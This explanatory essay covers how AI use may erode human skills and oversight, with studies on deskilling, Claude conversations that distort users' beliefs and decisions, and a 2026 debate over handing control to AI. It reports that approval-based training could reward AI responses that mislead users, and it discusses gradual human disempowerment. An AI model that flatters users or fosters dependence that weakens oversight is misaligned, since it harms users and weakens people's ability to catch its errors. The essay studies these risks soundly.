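To control AI, people also need to be able to tell when it is wrong. If working with AI weakens that ability, supervisors may keep their jobs but miss the errors they are supposed to catch.

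### What happens to skills

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared examinations done without it in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 39 more of the later examinations.

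The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, and something besides AI may have changed in those months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Okumura and colleagues did another colonoscopy study, and an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results "a reassuring signal".

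A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and it could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, which is about 15%, although the paper gives 17%. They were also not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them without AI.

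Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who let it write all their code scored 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%. The two who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

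The trial measured how well people learned something new, so it can't show whether they lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin's pilots may be better evidence of reliance. In the first, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. But people doing paid online tasks have a good reason to finish quickly.

Other experiments have found effects within a single session. In a reading test in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered questions with or without AI help, and then all of them worked alone. Those who had lost the help solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more of them. They may have lost patience more than ability. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*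 (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But they chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more.

Some results are more encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse alone than students who had not used AI. A version designed to tutor them largely removed the harm. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they were using it, but detected no loss or gain in skill afterwards. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people did better on their own after an AI system explained its advice by comparing options than after it justified only one.

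*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite competitions. This may be because elite competitors use AI to practise harder, while others use it to avoid practice. But the study infers AI use from traces in users' records and can't establish what caused the difference.

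None of these people became helpless. A detection rate that falls over three months might recover with practice, and airlines already make pilots practise flying by hand because autopilots do so much of the flying. Nobody has yet followed people who have used AI for everything since childhood, which would be the relevant test of whether whole societies could become helpless.

### People who let Claude decide

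According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants, while records of AI use can cover millions of conversations but don't measure learning. Such records can still show what people hand over to AI. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

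The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. They did not look for lost skills. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. There were signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

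Some people asked Claude to word their romantic messages, sent them as written, and later regretted it because the words weren't their own. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. At least moderate potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for this harm got higher approval than average. A company that trains its models on users' approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

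These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so random guesses would come that close at least half the time. When a problem is this rare, even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would outnumber the real cases. The study may also have missed many real cases, because people who act on bad advice don't always come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so they can't tell how many people had handed over a large part of their lives.

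### When dependence becomes a zoo

People can depend on others without losing control. Most city dwellers couldn't grow their own food or set a broken leg, but they are better off than their ancestors who had to. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She has lost a skill but can still go where she wants.

Dependence becomes zoo-like when people can neither withdraw from it nor influence its terms. In ordinary dependence, they can usually do at least one of these.

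| Who depends on what | Can they withdraw? | Do they have a say in the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver on GPS | Yes, with a map and some wrong turns | Very little |
| A programmer on an AI agent | Yes, but she would work more slowly | Little, though she can change supplier |
| A city on its power grid | Not without great harm | Yes, through elections and regulators |
| People after absolute disempowerment | No | No |

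Lost skills matter mostly because they make it harder to stop using the machines. A clinic whose doctors get worse at finding adenomas can retrain them. But if no doctor in the country had ever learned to find adenomas without AI, someone would have to rebuild the skill from old textbooks, and clinics would need the machines in the meantime.

People could also lose political influence without losing their skills. Capable doctors and engineers would have little influence over a government that could run its hospitals and power stations without them. Even if that government treated them well, it would be what Sparrow calls a master.

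### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, leading figures at AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand control to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the belief in a handover "the silent consensus". He told Axios that it is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everybody who holds it thinks a handover would be good. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

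On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic staff agree that people will safely give authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it, and often should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars clearly cause fewer deaths than human drivers, insisting on human drivers leads to avoidable deaths.

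Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to make better and faster decisions than democracies, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

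Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he calls his view of automating such tasks "mixed". He thinks automation could save many lives, but he would consider limits where it threatens jobs or lets AI systems build their successors without meaningful supervision. This broadly matches his earlier remarks. In February he told the *New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, but he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

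The distinction is sensible, but enough tasks can add up to governing. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Each request is a task, and a politician still signs the result. Amodei expects society, governments, companies and individual consumers to decide separately which tasks AI should do, and he doesn't want a single decision-maker. That seems right for a free society, but it also means that people could hand over most of their decisions without anyone having chosen that outcome.

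He also accused some rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since their companies sell much the same products as his. He has a point, because an agent that writes software unsupervised takes over the same decisions whichever company sells it. These executives all compete for customers and political favour, which is a reason to judge them more by their products and safeguards than by their slogans.

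Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, confirms that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements, but thinks no company has a workable alternative to a handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes an alternative in which people use AI to monitor AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones, but he thinks people will lose control on the present course. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad as one.

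An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". He thinks the organisations that have done best in recent decades bet on machines, and that whatever their original goals, they end up giving more of themselves to the machines' progress. His argument is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about competition, and it would apply even to a company whose leaders sincerely opposed a handover.
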